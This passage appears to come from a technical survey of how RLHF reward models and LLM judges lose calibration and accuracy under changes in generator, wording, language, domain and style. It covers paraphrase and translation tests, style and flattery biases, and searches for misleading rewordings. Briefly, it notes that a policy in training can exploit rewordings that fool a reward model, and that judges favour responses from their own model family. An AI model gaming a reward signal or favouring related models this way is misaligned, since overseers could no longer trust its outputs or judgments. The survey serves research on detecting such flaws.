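Calibration can vary even among familiar prompts. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on conversations with an assistant and collected 100 responses from the starting policy to each of ten test prompts. They compared each response's score with its rank among the responses to the same prompt. Most prompts deviated clearly, and by different amounts, from the straight line that all ten would have followed if scores rose evenly with rank.

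The same difference in rank can therefore produce a large score gap on one prompt and a small one on another. Some of this variation may be justified, because 100 answers to a simple factual question can be almost equally good. Balashankar and colleagues call the deviation miscalibration, but they did not compare the scores with human judgments, so we can't tell from their test whether the confidence was wrong. They also did not test prompt shift, since their prompts came from the same dataset as the training data.

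One remedy is to replace each response's score with the share of the starting policy's responses that score lower. This needs no labels. With 100 sampled responses per prompt, the error bound puts every estimated share within 14 percentage points of its true value with 95% probability. However, the share depends on which generator is used for comparison, so a mediocre response would get a high share against a weak generator and a low one against a strong generator. Evenly spread shares also don't show that the reward model ranks responses correctly, because a model that ranked them all in reverse would produce the same spread.

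*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares a broader range of prompts. Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, includes 16,038 user votes on responses from 20 language models. One of its measures is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25.

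The 13 trained reward models in the benchmark have a mean Brier score of 0.17 on English prompts and 0.14 on prompts in other languages, where ten of the 13 do better than in English. So a change of language doesn't always make confidence less reliable, even though the responses usually change language along with the prompts. But this Brier score concerns which of two generators is better overall, not which of two responses is better. A reward model can misjudge many pairs of responses with high confidence and still rank the generators well, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

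### Recalibration on labelled data

The simplest correction is temperature scaling. For a pair with score gap d, it replaces the confidence σ(|d|) with

σ(|d| / T),

where T is a positive number chosen to fit a set of labelled pairs. A T above 1 lowers every confidence. Like any rescaling of the scores, this leaves accuracy unchanged. It can only make the reward model's stated confidence match how often it is right.

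A value of T that suits one generator may not suit another. Suppose a reward model has 95% confidence on a group of pairs from the old generator and ranks 75% of them correctly. Setting T to 2.7 lowers the confidence to 75%, which matches the accuracy. If the reward model also has 95% confidence on a group of pairs from a new generator but ranks only 60% of them correctly, T would have to be 7.3 to lower the confidence to 60%. Keeping T at 2.7 would still give 75%, which is 15 points too high.

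Reward models' accuracy varies with the model that generated the answers. Frick and colleagues tested how well 13 reward models separate correct from incorrect answers by four language models on the same five benchmarks. The average AUROC (0.5 is chance) was 0.62 for answers from Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, 0.58 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.57 for GPT-4o-mini. These differences suggest why a correction might fail to transfer between generators, but they are not evidence that one did, because the study did not report calibration for each generator.

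Park and colleagues fitted temperature scaling and two similar methods on problems from the MATH training set, then tested whether they transferred to new problems. The methods worked fairly well for weak generators, whose success the reward model overestimated almost everywhere, but generally failed on AIME. A single adjustment can't lower the scores of hard problems without also lowering those of easy ones.

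Park and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the reward model itself to predict a range for the success rate, so that the correction could depend on the problem and the step. For the cautious end of the range, the training loss penalizes an overestimate nine times as heavily as an equally large underestimate. With the middle prediction, the ECE on AIME fell to between 0.4 and 9.8 points. However, the generators solved few AIME problems, so a model that always predicted a low success rate would also have a low ECE. Park and colleagues also appear to have fitted a separate correction for each generator, so their results only concern transfer between sets of problems, not between generators.

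Agnihotri and Kapoor tested both kinds of transfer, though not in a single controlled comparison. Their reward model gives a probability for each answer, and ordinary reward model scores are poor substitutes. When they applied the sigmoid directly to the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the results averaged 0.90, but only 47% of the answers were correct.

They corrected their own model's probability p with Platt scaling, which has two parameters:

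σ(a · ln[p / (1 − p)] + b).

The parameter a has the same role as 1/T, and b moves all probabilities up or down. Both were fitted on 1,024 answers to MATH problems from the four language models in the Frick benchmark. For comparison, the same correction was also fitted for a judge that is built on the same base model and gives its verdict through next-word probabilities. The table shows the ECE, in percentage points, after applying these corrections unchanged to other answers.

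| Answers | Reward model | Next-word judge |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, same four generators (used for fitting) | 4.8 | 6.2 |
| MATH, new generator during training | 7.4 | 14.1 |
| General knowledge, same four generators | 7.4 | 11.5 |
| Instruction following, same four generators | 7.5 | 30.0 |
| Graduate-level science, same four generators | 8.8 | 11.0 |
| Programming, same four generators | 14.2 | 23.3 |

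The new generator raised the ECE by 2.6 points for the reward model and 7.9 for the judge. Changing the subject while keeping the generators raised it by an average of 4.7 and 12.8 points, respectively. As in Park and colleagues' results, changing the problems did more harm on average, although the increase depended heavily on the subject. The comparison is rough because the new generator answered a different selection of MATH problems and each subject has its own way of checking answers.

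A transferred correction can also make calibration worse. On all four new subjects, the correction fitted on MATH lowered the reward model's ECE but raised the judge's. For instruction following, the judge's ECE rose from 19.9 to 30.0 points. New labels help. With 100 labelled programming answers, the reward model's ECE on programming fell from 14.2 to 9.0 points.

Part of the problem is that b depends on how often the generator is right. Of the answers used for fitting, 36% were correct. Suppose that the reward model separates right from wrong answers equally well for a new set of answers, of which only 17% are correct. By Bayes' rule, b should then change by

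ln(0.17 / 0.83) − ln(0.36 / 0.64) ≈ −1.01,

which lowers a probability of 50% to 27%. This helps to explain why the probabilities were too high on Agnihotri and Kapoor's hard problems, which had this success rate, and slightly too low in their main run, where the policy was right much more often than the generators used for fitting. A developer who knows roughly how often a new generator succeeds can therefore predict the direction of the error, and can correct part of it by changing b alone.

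Comparisons between two responses have no parameter like b, because a 70% probability that the first response is better must become 30% when the responses are swapped. This removes one obstacle to transfer between generators. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) tested such transfer for judges that give a verdict only when their confidence exceeds a threshold. The threshold is set using human-labelled comparisons and is meant to keep agreement with people above a chosen level. The paper randomly split the language models in a Chatbot Arena dataset into two groups 1,000 times, each time setting the threshold on responses from one group and testing it on the other. Agreement stayed above the chosen level in more than 90% of the splits, and the judges gave a verdict on slightly fewer comparisons.

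This is the best evidence that a confidence threshold can still work when the generator changes, but the test was mild. A threshold requires only that accuracy above it is high enough, not that confidence matches accuracy at every level. Random splits also tend to put strong and weak language models in both groups. Developers usually adopt a new generator that is stronger than any in the labelled data, and a split by release date or quality would better match that case.

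## Changed wording in explicit and implicit reward models

Responses from a new generator differ from the old ones in both content and wording. Razin and colleagues isolated the effect of wording on explicit and implicit reward models by paraphrasing or translating existing responses while keeping the prompts unchanged. They also tested both types on mathematics and code, a domain shift that changes prompts and responses together. Among models trained on general chat, explicit models lost more accuracy on mathematics and code than on paraphrased or translated responses, and the reverse was true of implicit models.

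Lin and colleagues had already found implicit reward models less accurate than explicit ones on shifted data. An implicit model's score for a response rises with the response's probability, but the model can learn to rank responses without learning to write them, because ranking requires only a relative change in probability. If training doubles a correct response's probability from one in a billion to two in a billion, its score rises by β ln 2, and the model will still almost never write it. This counts against one proposed explanation for the lower accuracy, which was that an implicit model has to learn to write good responses as well as recognize them.

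Razin and colleagues confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Finding such a route is believed to be much harder than checking one. On new networks, the implicit models distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time and the explicit models 98.0%, but the implicit models failed to generate any correct routes.

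### How one comparison changes other scores

The explanation that Razin and colleagues propose comes from following a single training step. A language model converts a text into a list of numbers, its hidden representation h. An explicit reward model multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

r(x, y) = ⟨u, h(x, y)⟩,

where u is the list of weights and ⟨ , ⟩ stands for this multiply-and-add operation. Suppose that training changes only u and leaves the representations fixed. One gradient step on the Bradley-Terry loss for a training pair, with learning rate η, adds to u the amount

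η · g · [h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)], where g = σ(r(x, y⁻) − r(x, y⁺)).

The factor g is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong order. The score of an unseen response y′ to a prompt x′ then changes by

η · g · ⟨h(x′, y′), h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)⟩.

A new response's score rises if its representation is more closely aligned with the chosen response's than with the rejected one's. The wording affects the score only through this representation. If "Yes" and "Certainly" have similar representations, a comparison that favors "Yes" over "No" also raises the score of "Certainly".

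An implicit reward model uses the representation to predict the next token. Each token v in the vocabulary has its own list of weights U_v, and the probability that v follows the prompt x is

π(v|x) = e^⟨U_v, h(x)⟩ / Σ e^⟨U_w, h(x)⟩, summed over all tokens w.

Take responses of one token each, and again keep the representations fixed. A training step adds η · g · β · h(x) to the weights of the chosen token and subtracts the same amount from those of the rejected token. The weights of all other tokens stay the same, but their probabilities still change because probabilities must sum to 1. For a token y′ that is neither the chosen nor the rejected one, the score after prompt x′ changes by approximately

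η · g · β² · ⟨h(x′), h(x)⟩ · [π(y⁻|x′) − π(y⁺|x′)].

Suppose the two prompts have similar representations and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 50% and "No" 20%. Training the model to prefer "Yes" to "No" then lowers the score of "Certainly", even though it means the same as "Yes". Because the formula does not contain y′, the score of "Never" falls by exactly as much, and the training does not change how the model ranks "Certainly" and "Never".

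For longer responses, the formula compares every token of the new response with every token of the two training responses. Let a be a token in the new response and b a token in the chosen one, and let P and Q be the model's next-token probabilities at those two places. The pair contributes to the change in score in proportion to

ρ = [1 if a = b, otherwise 0] − Q(a) − P(b) + Σ P(v) · Q(v), summed over all tokens v,

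multiplied by the similarity between the representations of the text before a and the text before b. Tokens in the rejected response contribute in the same way with the opposite sign.

Suppose the model assigns probability 0.4 to "yes" and 0.3 to "certainly" at both places, and spreads the rest thinly over many other tokens, so the sum is about 0.25. If both responses have "yes", ρ is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.45. If the new response has "certainly" instead, ρ is −0.3 − 0.4 + 0.25 = −0.45, so replacing the word with a synonym turns a gain into an equally large loss. With one-token responses, the chosen and rejected tokens follow the same prompt, so the parts of ρ that depend on the new word cancel. In longer responses, the tokens follow different text, so these parts need not cancel, and a paraphrase of a preferred answer can rank below a paraphrase of a rejected one.

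### Unseen answers and unseen prompts

The paper's Theorem 2 turns the one-token case into a formal result. It makes these assumptions:

- The representations are fixed, so training changes only u in the explicit model and U in the implicit one.
- All responses in training and testing have one token, and no test response appears in the training data.
- Both types are capable of ranking every training pair correctly.
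- The learning rate is small, and the implicit model's reference is the language model from which training began.

Both types then reach 100% accuracy on the training pairs. On the test pairs, the implicit model's accuracy stays at exactly 50% throughout training because it scores the two responses in each pair equally. The explicit model eventually ranks correctly every test pair that u* ranks correctly, where u* is the smallest-norm weight vector for which ⟨u*, h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)⟩ is at least 1 on every training pair. This guarantee depends on the language model's representations, so the explicit model could also fail if the language model represented "Certainly" as more like "No" than "Yes".

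Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, studied the converse case, in which the prompts are new and the answers familiar. In one of their examples, the prompt asks whether a statement is something the model would say, and the answer is yes or no. With fixed representations, the effect of a training pair on a new pair is proportional to

(overlap between the answers) · ⟨h(x′), h(x)⟩.

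The overlap is 2 if both pairs have the same chosen and rejected tokens, −2 if the order is reversed and 0 if they share no tokens. A new prompt with a similar representation therefore benefits from training, and Im and Li prove that under certain conditions the implicit model ranks most such pairs correctly. With new answers the overlap is zero, so having similar prompts does not help. Response shift is clearly worse than prompt shift in this simplified setting, but the result covers only implicit models with very short answers, and the new prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts.

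### Paraphrases of agreement and disagreement

Razin and colleagues then trained whole networks on longer answers. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen response always agreed, as in "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected one always disagreed, as in "My judgement: never". They used 80 prompts for training and 40 for testing, and four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

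| Responses | Prompts | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training and new | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased | Training | 100% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrased | New | 100% | 1.9% |

The explicit models succeeded because the language models already had different representations for agreement and disagreement. Before any preference training, the weights u* computed from the original responses correctly ranked all the paraphrased pairs in the instruction-tuned models and about 97% of them in the others.

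The implicit models almost always preferred disagreement, so their accuracy was far below the 50% in the theorem. The incomplete cancellation in longer responses allows this, but the choice of paraphrases may also be responsible. Both chosen paraphrases begin with "My response would be", and two of the four rejected training responses begin with "My judgement". A model that learned to make "My" a less likely opening would penalize the correct paraphrases for their first word. It would still be relying on exact tokens, but other paraphrases might give a result much closer to 50%. The test has only two paraphrases on each side, so a larger and more varied set would give a better estimate.

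Agreement is always the right answer, so a reward model can rank every pair without using the prompt. The equal accuracy on training and new prompts therefore doesn't show how prompt shift affects reward models.

### Rewritten chat responses

For a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues trained both types of reward model on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase the responses in 200 test pairs or translate them into French or Spanish, and left the prompts and preference labels unchanged. For domain shift, they used mathematics and code from RewardBench (an earlier version of RewardBench 2) and the mathematics benchmark RewardMATH. The table shows mean accuracy and its change, in percentage points, from accuracy on the original UltraFeedback responses.

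| Test data | Explicit | Change | Implicit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original | 75.2% | | 64.6% | |
| Paraphrased | 68.7% | −6.5 | 57.9% | −6.7 |
| French | 64.5% | −10.7 | 61.6% | −3.0 |
| Spanish | 66.2% | −9.0 | 61.2% | −3.4 |
| **Wording shift, mean** | 66.5% | −8.7 | 60.2% | −4.4 |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | −23.9 | 73.7% | +9.1 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | −15.8 | 59.3% | −5.3 |
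| RewardBench code | 75.4% | +0.2 | 83.0% | +18.4 |
| **Domain shift, mean** | 62.1% | −13.1 | 72.0% | +7.4 |

For the explicit models, accuracy fell by 13.1 points under domain shift and 8.7 points under wording shift. The entire drop under domain shift came from mathematics, since accuracy on code was the same as on UltraFeedback. For the implicit models, accuracy fell by 4.4 points under wording shift but was higher in the new domains than on familiar data.

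The explicit models were more accurate on the reworded responses in most comparisons, so the paper concludes that implicit models are less robust to rewording. But the explicit models were also more accurate on the original responses, and they lost more points when the responses were reworded. Paraphrasing removed 26% of the explicit models' margin over random guessing and 46% of the implicit models' margin, which fits the theory. Translation removed 39% of the margin for the explicit models and 22% for the implicit ones. This doesn't fit the theory, because a French response shares fewer tokens with the English training data than an English paraphrase does, so translation should have harmed the implicit models more than paraphrasing did.

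Razin and colleagues point out that even ordinary test responses use different words from the training responses, so sensitivity to wording could explain why the implicit models were less accurate from the start. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the size of the further drop a poor test of the theory.

In tests with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they ruled out two other differences between the types as causes of the gap. An implicit score depends on the representations at every token, while an explicit score uses only the last one, but the gap remained when the explicit model averaged all the representations. An implicit score also subtracts the reference model's log probability, but the gap remained when the implicit model had no reference. They also trained a third type of reward model, whose score is the probability that a language model answers "Yes" when asked whether a response is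 correct. Its accuracy was 71.4% on the original responses, 66.6% under wording shift and 61.6% under domain shift, so it too lost more accuracy under domain shift than under wording shift.

The translation results extend those of LeVine and colleagues, whose base model was probably trained on little foreign-language text. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 were trained on far more French and Spanish, yet the explicit reward models still lost about 10 points. Unfamiliar languages therefore probably don't fully explain the earlier result.

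Paraphrasing may have changed which response in a pair is better, as translation may have done with LeVine and colleagues' summaries. Razin and colleagues read 40 of the paraphrases and found that 39 kept their meaning, and GPT-5 mini flagged 9 of all 400 as doubtful. Both checks compared each paraphrase with its original, not with the other response in the pair, so they could have missed a change in which response is better.

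With 200 pairs, the sampling error of a single accuracy is about 3 points. Averaging over six language models doesn't remove it, because all six are tested on the same pairs. Comparing each pair with its rewritten version would be more precise. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) do this in *Reward Auditor*. They measure how much the rewrite lowers the probability that the reward model gives to the better response, then divide the mean drop by the standard deviation of the drop across pairs. This measure also captures a loss of confidence that doesn't change which response the model ranks higher.

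### Reward models trained on mathematics

Razin and colleagues repeated the comparison with reward models trained on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH. They tested the wording shift on RewardBench mathematics, and tested the domain shift on code and the four versions of UltraFeedback.

| Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Wording shift (RewardBench mathematics) | 98.8% | 51.5% |
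| Domain shift, mean | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The change of wording did not lower the explicit models' accuracy, but the new domains lowered it by 46.6 points, almost to chance. Each shift lowered the implicit models' accuracy by about 46 points. The domain figures are averages, and accuracy varied by subject. On UltraFeedback, both types scored below 50% in all four versions, but on code the explicit models reached 60.4% and the implicit ones 74.0%.

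This experiment changes the source of the responses and the mistakes in them as well as the wording, so it is more like the tests with new generators than a paraphrase test. *AceMath* (2024) explains that RewardBench and RewardMATH both use problems from the MATH500 collection but differ in their solutions. RewardBench pairs a correct solution written by a person with an incorrect one from GPT-4. RewardMATH has a correct solution that GPT-4 rewrote and nine incorrect ones from language models. This shift did not measurably hurt the explicit models' results.

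Superficial differences between correct and incorrect responses may have helped reward models score well on RewardBench. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *reWordBench* that every correct solution to RewardBench's mathematics problems puts its final answer in a box, and every incorrect one puts it under an "Answer" heading. When they swapped the two formats, one leading reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%.

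The 97% accuracy on RewardMATH itself may also be partly due to memorization. According to *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the benchmark covers only 483 problems. Razin and colleagues drew their training and test pairs at random from the same set. If the draw was even across problems, about 88% of the test pairs contained a correct solution that had also appeared in training. An implicit model could rank those pairs by remembering the correct solution, which would no longer help once the solutions came from a different author. Splitting the data by problem would have prevented this.

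### What the domain tests measure

Among the reward models trained on UltraFeedback, the implicit models scored 73.7% on RewardBench mathematics and the explicit models scored 51.3%. On RewardMATH, which draws on the same collection of problems, they scored 59.3% and 59.4%. Since the implicit models' 22-point advantage disappears on RewardMATH, the subject alone can't explain it.

Length is a possible cause. An implicit reward model's score is a sum of one term per token, so if the average term is negative, longer solutions tend to score lower. In RewardBench mathematics, the correct solutions are usually shorter. Nobody has tested this explanation, but one could do so by comparing explicit and implicit models on pairs in which both solutions have the same length.

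The tests also differ in difficulty. The implicit models were 18 points more accurate on code than on the kind of data they were trained on, which suggests that the code pairs are easier to rank. The new domain may therefore have hurt the explicit models even though their accuracy on code was unchanged, because a reward model trained on code might have scored much higher. In mathematics, where such a comparison exists, explicit models trained on RewardMATH reached 98.8% on RewardBench mathematics, 47.5 points above those trained on UltraFeedback. The answer formats and the overlap in problems probably inflate this difference, but it is far larger than any loss from rewording.

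There is thus good evidence that moving to mathematics harms explicit models trained on chat more than changing the wording does. This evidence doesn't show whether the new prompts or the new responses are responsible, because mathematical solutions differ from chat responses as much as the problems differ from chat prompts. Scoring chat-style and textbook-style solutions to the same problems would help separate the two causes.

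### Training on paraphrases

Average accuracy on ordinary paraphrases can also understate how vulnerable a reward model is to rewording. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes how rewordings chosen to mislead an explicit reward model can reverse its preference without changing the meaning. A policy may also find such wordings during training.

Wu and colleagues tried to make explicit reward models less sensitive by training them on paraphrases. Their training data has a human rating s for each response y. They generated a paraphrase y′ of each response and minimized

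[r(x, y) − s]² + α · [r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]².

The second term penalizes any difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase, and α sets the penalty's strength. When both prompts and responses were paraphrased in the tests, a reward model trained without the penalty lost 5.0 points on ordinary chat and 11.8 on safety questions. With the penalty, the losses fell to 1.4 and 3.9 points. The penalty made little difference on harder chat questions (6.6 and 6.4 points) or on mathematics and code (4.9 and 5.5).

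It also reduced the losses from other alterations, such as typing errors and added punctuation, in all four categories, but it lowered accuracy on the unaltered pairs by 1.7 to 5.7 points. In preliminary experiments, Wu and colleagues found that paraphrasing the prompts during training worked less well than paraphrasing the responses.

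## Length, format and closeness in quality

Paraphrasing and translation change the words of a response but keep most of its other features. A new generator usually changes more than the wording. It may write longer answers, use more lists, flatter the user or share recognizable habits with other models of its family. Its responses to a given prompt may also be closer to one another in quality, which makes them harder for any reward model to rank, even one trained on many of that generator's responses.

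### Length and layout

A few extra words can raise a reward model's score more than a factual error lowers it. In an example from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for reward models, one model gave 4.48 to a one-sentence answer that correctly says Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics then raised the wrong answer's score to 4.66.

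To measure such effects, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write both responses to about four fifths of the prompts, so that a reward model couldn't pick the correct one by detecting a stronger generator's style. The other prompts were harmful requests, for which an uncensored Llama model wrote the unsafe responses. GPT-4o tends to write detailed answers in Markdown, with headings, bold type and lists. The researchers had it remove the Markdown from each response and then summarize the plain text, which gave three styles. In the chat questions, the correct responses average 423 tokens with Markdown, 351 as plain text and 40 as summaries.

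They compared every version of the correct response with every version of the wrong one and averaged the accuracies in three groups. The table shows four of the 20 reward models with the best overall results, and the mean of all 20.

| Reward model | Correct response more elaborate | Same style | Wrong response more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
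| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| **Mean of 20** | 83.1% | 69.8% | 46.0% |

The reward models' mean accuracy was 24 points lower when the wrong response had the more elaborate style than when the styles matched. Models that favored elaborate style about as strongly as correctness would rank about half of such pairs correctly, so an accuracy near 50% doesn't mean that they were guessing. On mathematics, they favored style more strongly than correctness, and Skywork ranked only 28.4% of the pairs with a more elaborate wrong response correctly.

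The three styles don't separate the effects of length and layout, because removing the Markdown from correct responses also shortened them, from 720 to 500 tokens in mathematics and from 385 to 172 in the safety questions. Summaries also lose content, and a person might reasonably prefer a detailed answer with one error to a brief answer with none. This objection is weaker for mathematics, where the summaries still average 319 tokens and a wrong solution is of little use at any length.

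An elaborate style doesn't always raise a response's score. SOLAR, an implicit reward model, was most accurate when the wrong response was the more elaborate one. This may be because implicit scores can penalize length, but another implicit model, Tulu 2 DPO 13B, showed the usual pattern. Its accuracy was 86.9% when the right response was more elaborate, 66.7% when the styles matched and 37.7% when the wrong response was more elaborate.

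Zang and colleagues changed both responses in a pair instead of one. They tested 26 reward models on the chat questions from RM-Bench and altered the prompts in separate tests. The table shows their effect sizes, averaged over all 26 models. A positive effect size means the reward model became less confident in the better response.

| Altered part | Change | Mean effect size | Models with a significant loss |
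|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Quotation marks and other emphasis | 0.04 | 2 |
| Prompt | Extra spaces around punctuation | 0.03 | 3 |
| Prompt | Random username added | 0.15 | 12 |
| Prompt | Random web link added | 0.17 | 13 |
| Prompt | Typing errors | 0.14 | 11 |
| Responses | Longer version | 0.03 | 4 |
| Responses | Markdown | 0.10 | 9 |
| Responses | Synonyms | 0.24 | 20 |
| Responses | Translation | 0.38 | 22 |
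| Responses | Translation, longer and with Markdown | 0.15 | 11 |

Zang and colleagues conclude that changes to responses do more harm than changes to prompts. The average effect size was 0.18 for responses and 0.11 for prompts, but the difference comes entirely from synonyms and translation. Lengthening both responses had almost no average effect, and half of the reward models became more confident in the correct ranking. The test has only 129 chat questions, so the standard error of a single effect size is about 0.09, and many of the small values for individual models may be noise.

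These results are compatible with the large style effects in RM-Bench. If length raises both responses' scores by the same amount, the difference between them stays the same. Accuracy may therefore barely change with a generator whose answers are uniformly longer, but it could fall considerably with one whose answers vary in length and layout from sample to sample. This may also explain why Zang and colleagues found reward models robust on mathematics and code, even though style badly misled Skywork in those domains in RM-Bench. The reward models' accuracy on code also had little room to fall, since even the 20 best were right on only 50% to 59% of those pairs.

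Zang and colleagues also tested whether these weaknesses affect training. They trained policies against five reward models with small losses in the earlier tests and five with large ones. They did this once under normal conditions and once with altered prompts and instructions that made the policy vary its style. GPT-5 then compared the two policies for each reward model. The greater a reward model's earlier losses, the less often its policy from the altered conditions won (a rank correlation of −0.88). Choosing reward models from the two extremes makes the correlation look stronger than it would across all 26. The altered conditions also changed prompts and responses together, so the result doesn't show which change lowered the win rate.

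Reward models can also rely on markers unrelated to quality, such as the boxed answers in RewardBench's mathematics problems. Wu and colleagues tested other markers, for example by adding the comment "# bad" to every line of a correct program and "# good" to every line of an incorrect one. Of the seven explicit reward models they tested, the model that was originally most accurate lost first place after 18 of 28 edits, some of which also changed the prompt. A developer who picks a reward model by its accuracy on one format may therefore pick the wrong one for a generator that formats its responses differently.

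### Tone, jargon and vagueness

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tests five features one at a time: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote each response to strengthen one feature, then rewrote the result to weaken that feature again. The test compares the two rewrites, so that any side effects of rewriting appear in both. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the study compared their majority verdicts with the choices of four explicit reward models and three language-model judges.

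Reward models and people disagreed least about lists. The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists about as much, and the models differed from the human majority on only 12.6% of pairs. The models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time. For jargon and for vagueness, they disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance.

People chose the flattering version 50% of the time. The reward models chose it about as often, and the judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. Despite their similar rates, the reward models and people disagreed on 40.6% of pairs. That is only a little better than the 50% expected from two evaluators who each choose the flattering version half the time, independently of one another.

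GPT-4o wrote all the original responses, so the experiment measures the effect of a given change in tone but not how much tone varies between generators. A developer would need both to predict the harm from a new generator.

The training data partly explain the reward models' preferences. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response had a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the presence of a feature had a mean correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's choices. The reward models seem to have amplified weak tendencies in the data.

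Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct this by taking pairs in which neither response had a given feature, having GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected response, and training the reward models to keep preferring the chosen one. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose by 4.7 points for lists and 3.8 for flattery, because the reward models had not overvalued those features. Developers should therefore compare a reward model's preferences with people's before they train it to avoid a feature.

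These tests all concern features that researchers already suspected. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, looked for failures without choosing features in advance. They started from a policy trained on the same preferences as the reward model, so its responses should be good. At each step they considered the policy's most likely next tokens and picked one that lowered the reward, with an extra term to keep the text fluent. This produces good responses that the reward model underrates. Reversing the procedure, with a policy trained on flipped preferences, produces bad responses that the reward model overrates.

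Random edits and rewrites aimed at known features also found overrated bad responses, but they were poor at finding underrated good ones. These failures appear to depend on the particular reward model, so a general list of biases would miss many of them. Pathmanathan and Huang applied their search to 5% of the training pairs and retrained the reward model with the failures they found. On average, the retrained model lost less accuracy when test responses contained padding or had harmful words in capitals, repeated or misspelled.

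### Preferences for a model family

A judge that often chooses its own responses may simply write better ones. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, separated the two explanations by reanalysing an experiment in which five language models described products, research papers and films. The same five models then acted as judges and chose between each model's description and one written by a person. The analysis fits the share of choices in favour of the model's text as

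overall mean + generator effect + judge effect + γ (only when judge and generator are the same model).

The generator effect measures how much all judges favor a model's text, and the judge effect measures how much a judge favors model-written text in general. The remaining term, γ, measures the extra preference for one's own text. It was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. In this experiment, the judges' shared preference for model-written text over human text was much larger. Judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, depending on the judge, while people did so 36% of the time.

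Yang, Hu and colleagues tried to hold quality fixed instead in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026). GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored responses from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two responses as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. They then measured how often a judge chose its own response and subtracted a baseline from comparisons that included none of its responses. Of 20 judges, eight favoured their own responses, nine disfavoured them and three were close to neutral. However, GPT-5 and Gemini differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same response, over twice the threshold, so many of the pairs may not have been equal in quality.

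The evidence that judges favour related models is more consistent. Żatuchin reviews later experiments that excluded a judge's own responses and still found advantages of about 3 to 12 points for models from the same family. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, reports modest leniency towards related models among three judges, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, after adjusting for each judge's strictness and each generator's failure rate.

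Style accounts for part of judges' preference for their own responses. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared judges' choices with reference verdicts, so that a judge's choice of its own response didn't count as bias when that response was better. Rewriting both responses in the same style reduced self-preference by a third to a half.

Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly prefer responses from their own base model, even when the comparison includes only reward models with the same training data. Reward models trained on the Tulu preferences, which include responses from a Tulu model, also ranked Tulu responses higher than those trained on Skywork data did. Inherited preferences and familiarity with particular responses therefore both seem to contribute. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) also found systematic differences in values between reward models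 built on Llama and those built on Gemma, even after training on identical data with identical settings.

### The same error on closer pairs

Suppose that one response is better than another by exactly 1 point, and that a reward model's error in measuring the difference follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. It ranks the pair correctly unless the error exceeds 1 point in the wrong direction, so it is right 84% of the time. In general,

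accuracy = Φ(quality gap / standard deviation of the error),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. If the gap shrinks to half a point, the same reward model with the same error is right 69% of the time. At a quarter of a point it is right 60% of the time, and at a tenth, 54%.

Unfamiliar responses can cause the same drop in accuracy. If the quality gap remains 1 point but the error doubles, accuracy is again Φ(1/2), or 69%. The next table compares the two cases, assuming the scores are scaled so that the reward model is well calibrated on the original pairs. The last column is the share of wrong choices times the quality gap.

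| Pairs | Quality gap | Standard deviation of the error | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Quality lost per choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 84% | 84% | 0.16 |
| Closer in quality | 0.5 | 1 | 69% | 80% | 0.15 |
| Unfamiliar | 1 | 2 | 69% | 88% | 0.31 |

Whether the reward model's confidence rises or falls can help show if accuracy dropped because the paired responses are closer in quality or because the model makes larger errors. Closer pairs have smaller score gaps, which lowers confidence, while larger errors spread the scores out and raise it. Accuracy alone can't distinguish the two causes, and neither can overconfidence, which occurs in both cases. The change in confidence is not a reliable clue if the model gives all unfamiliar responses similar scores.

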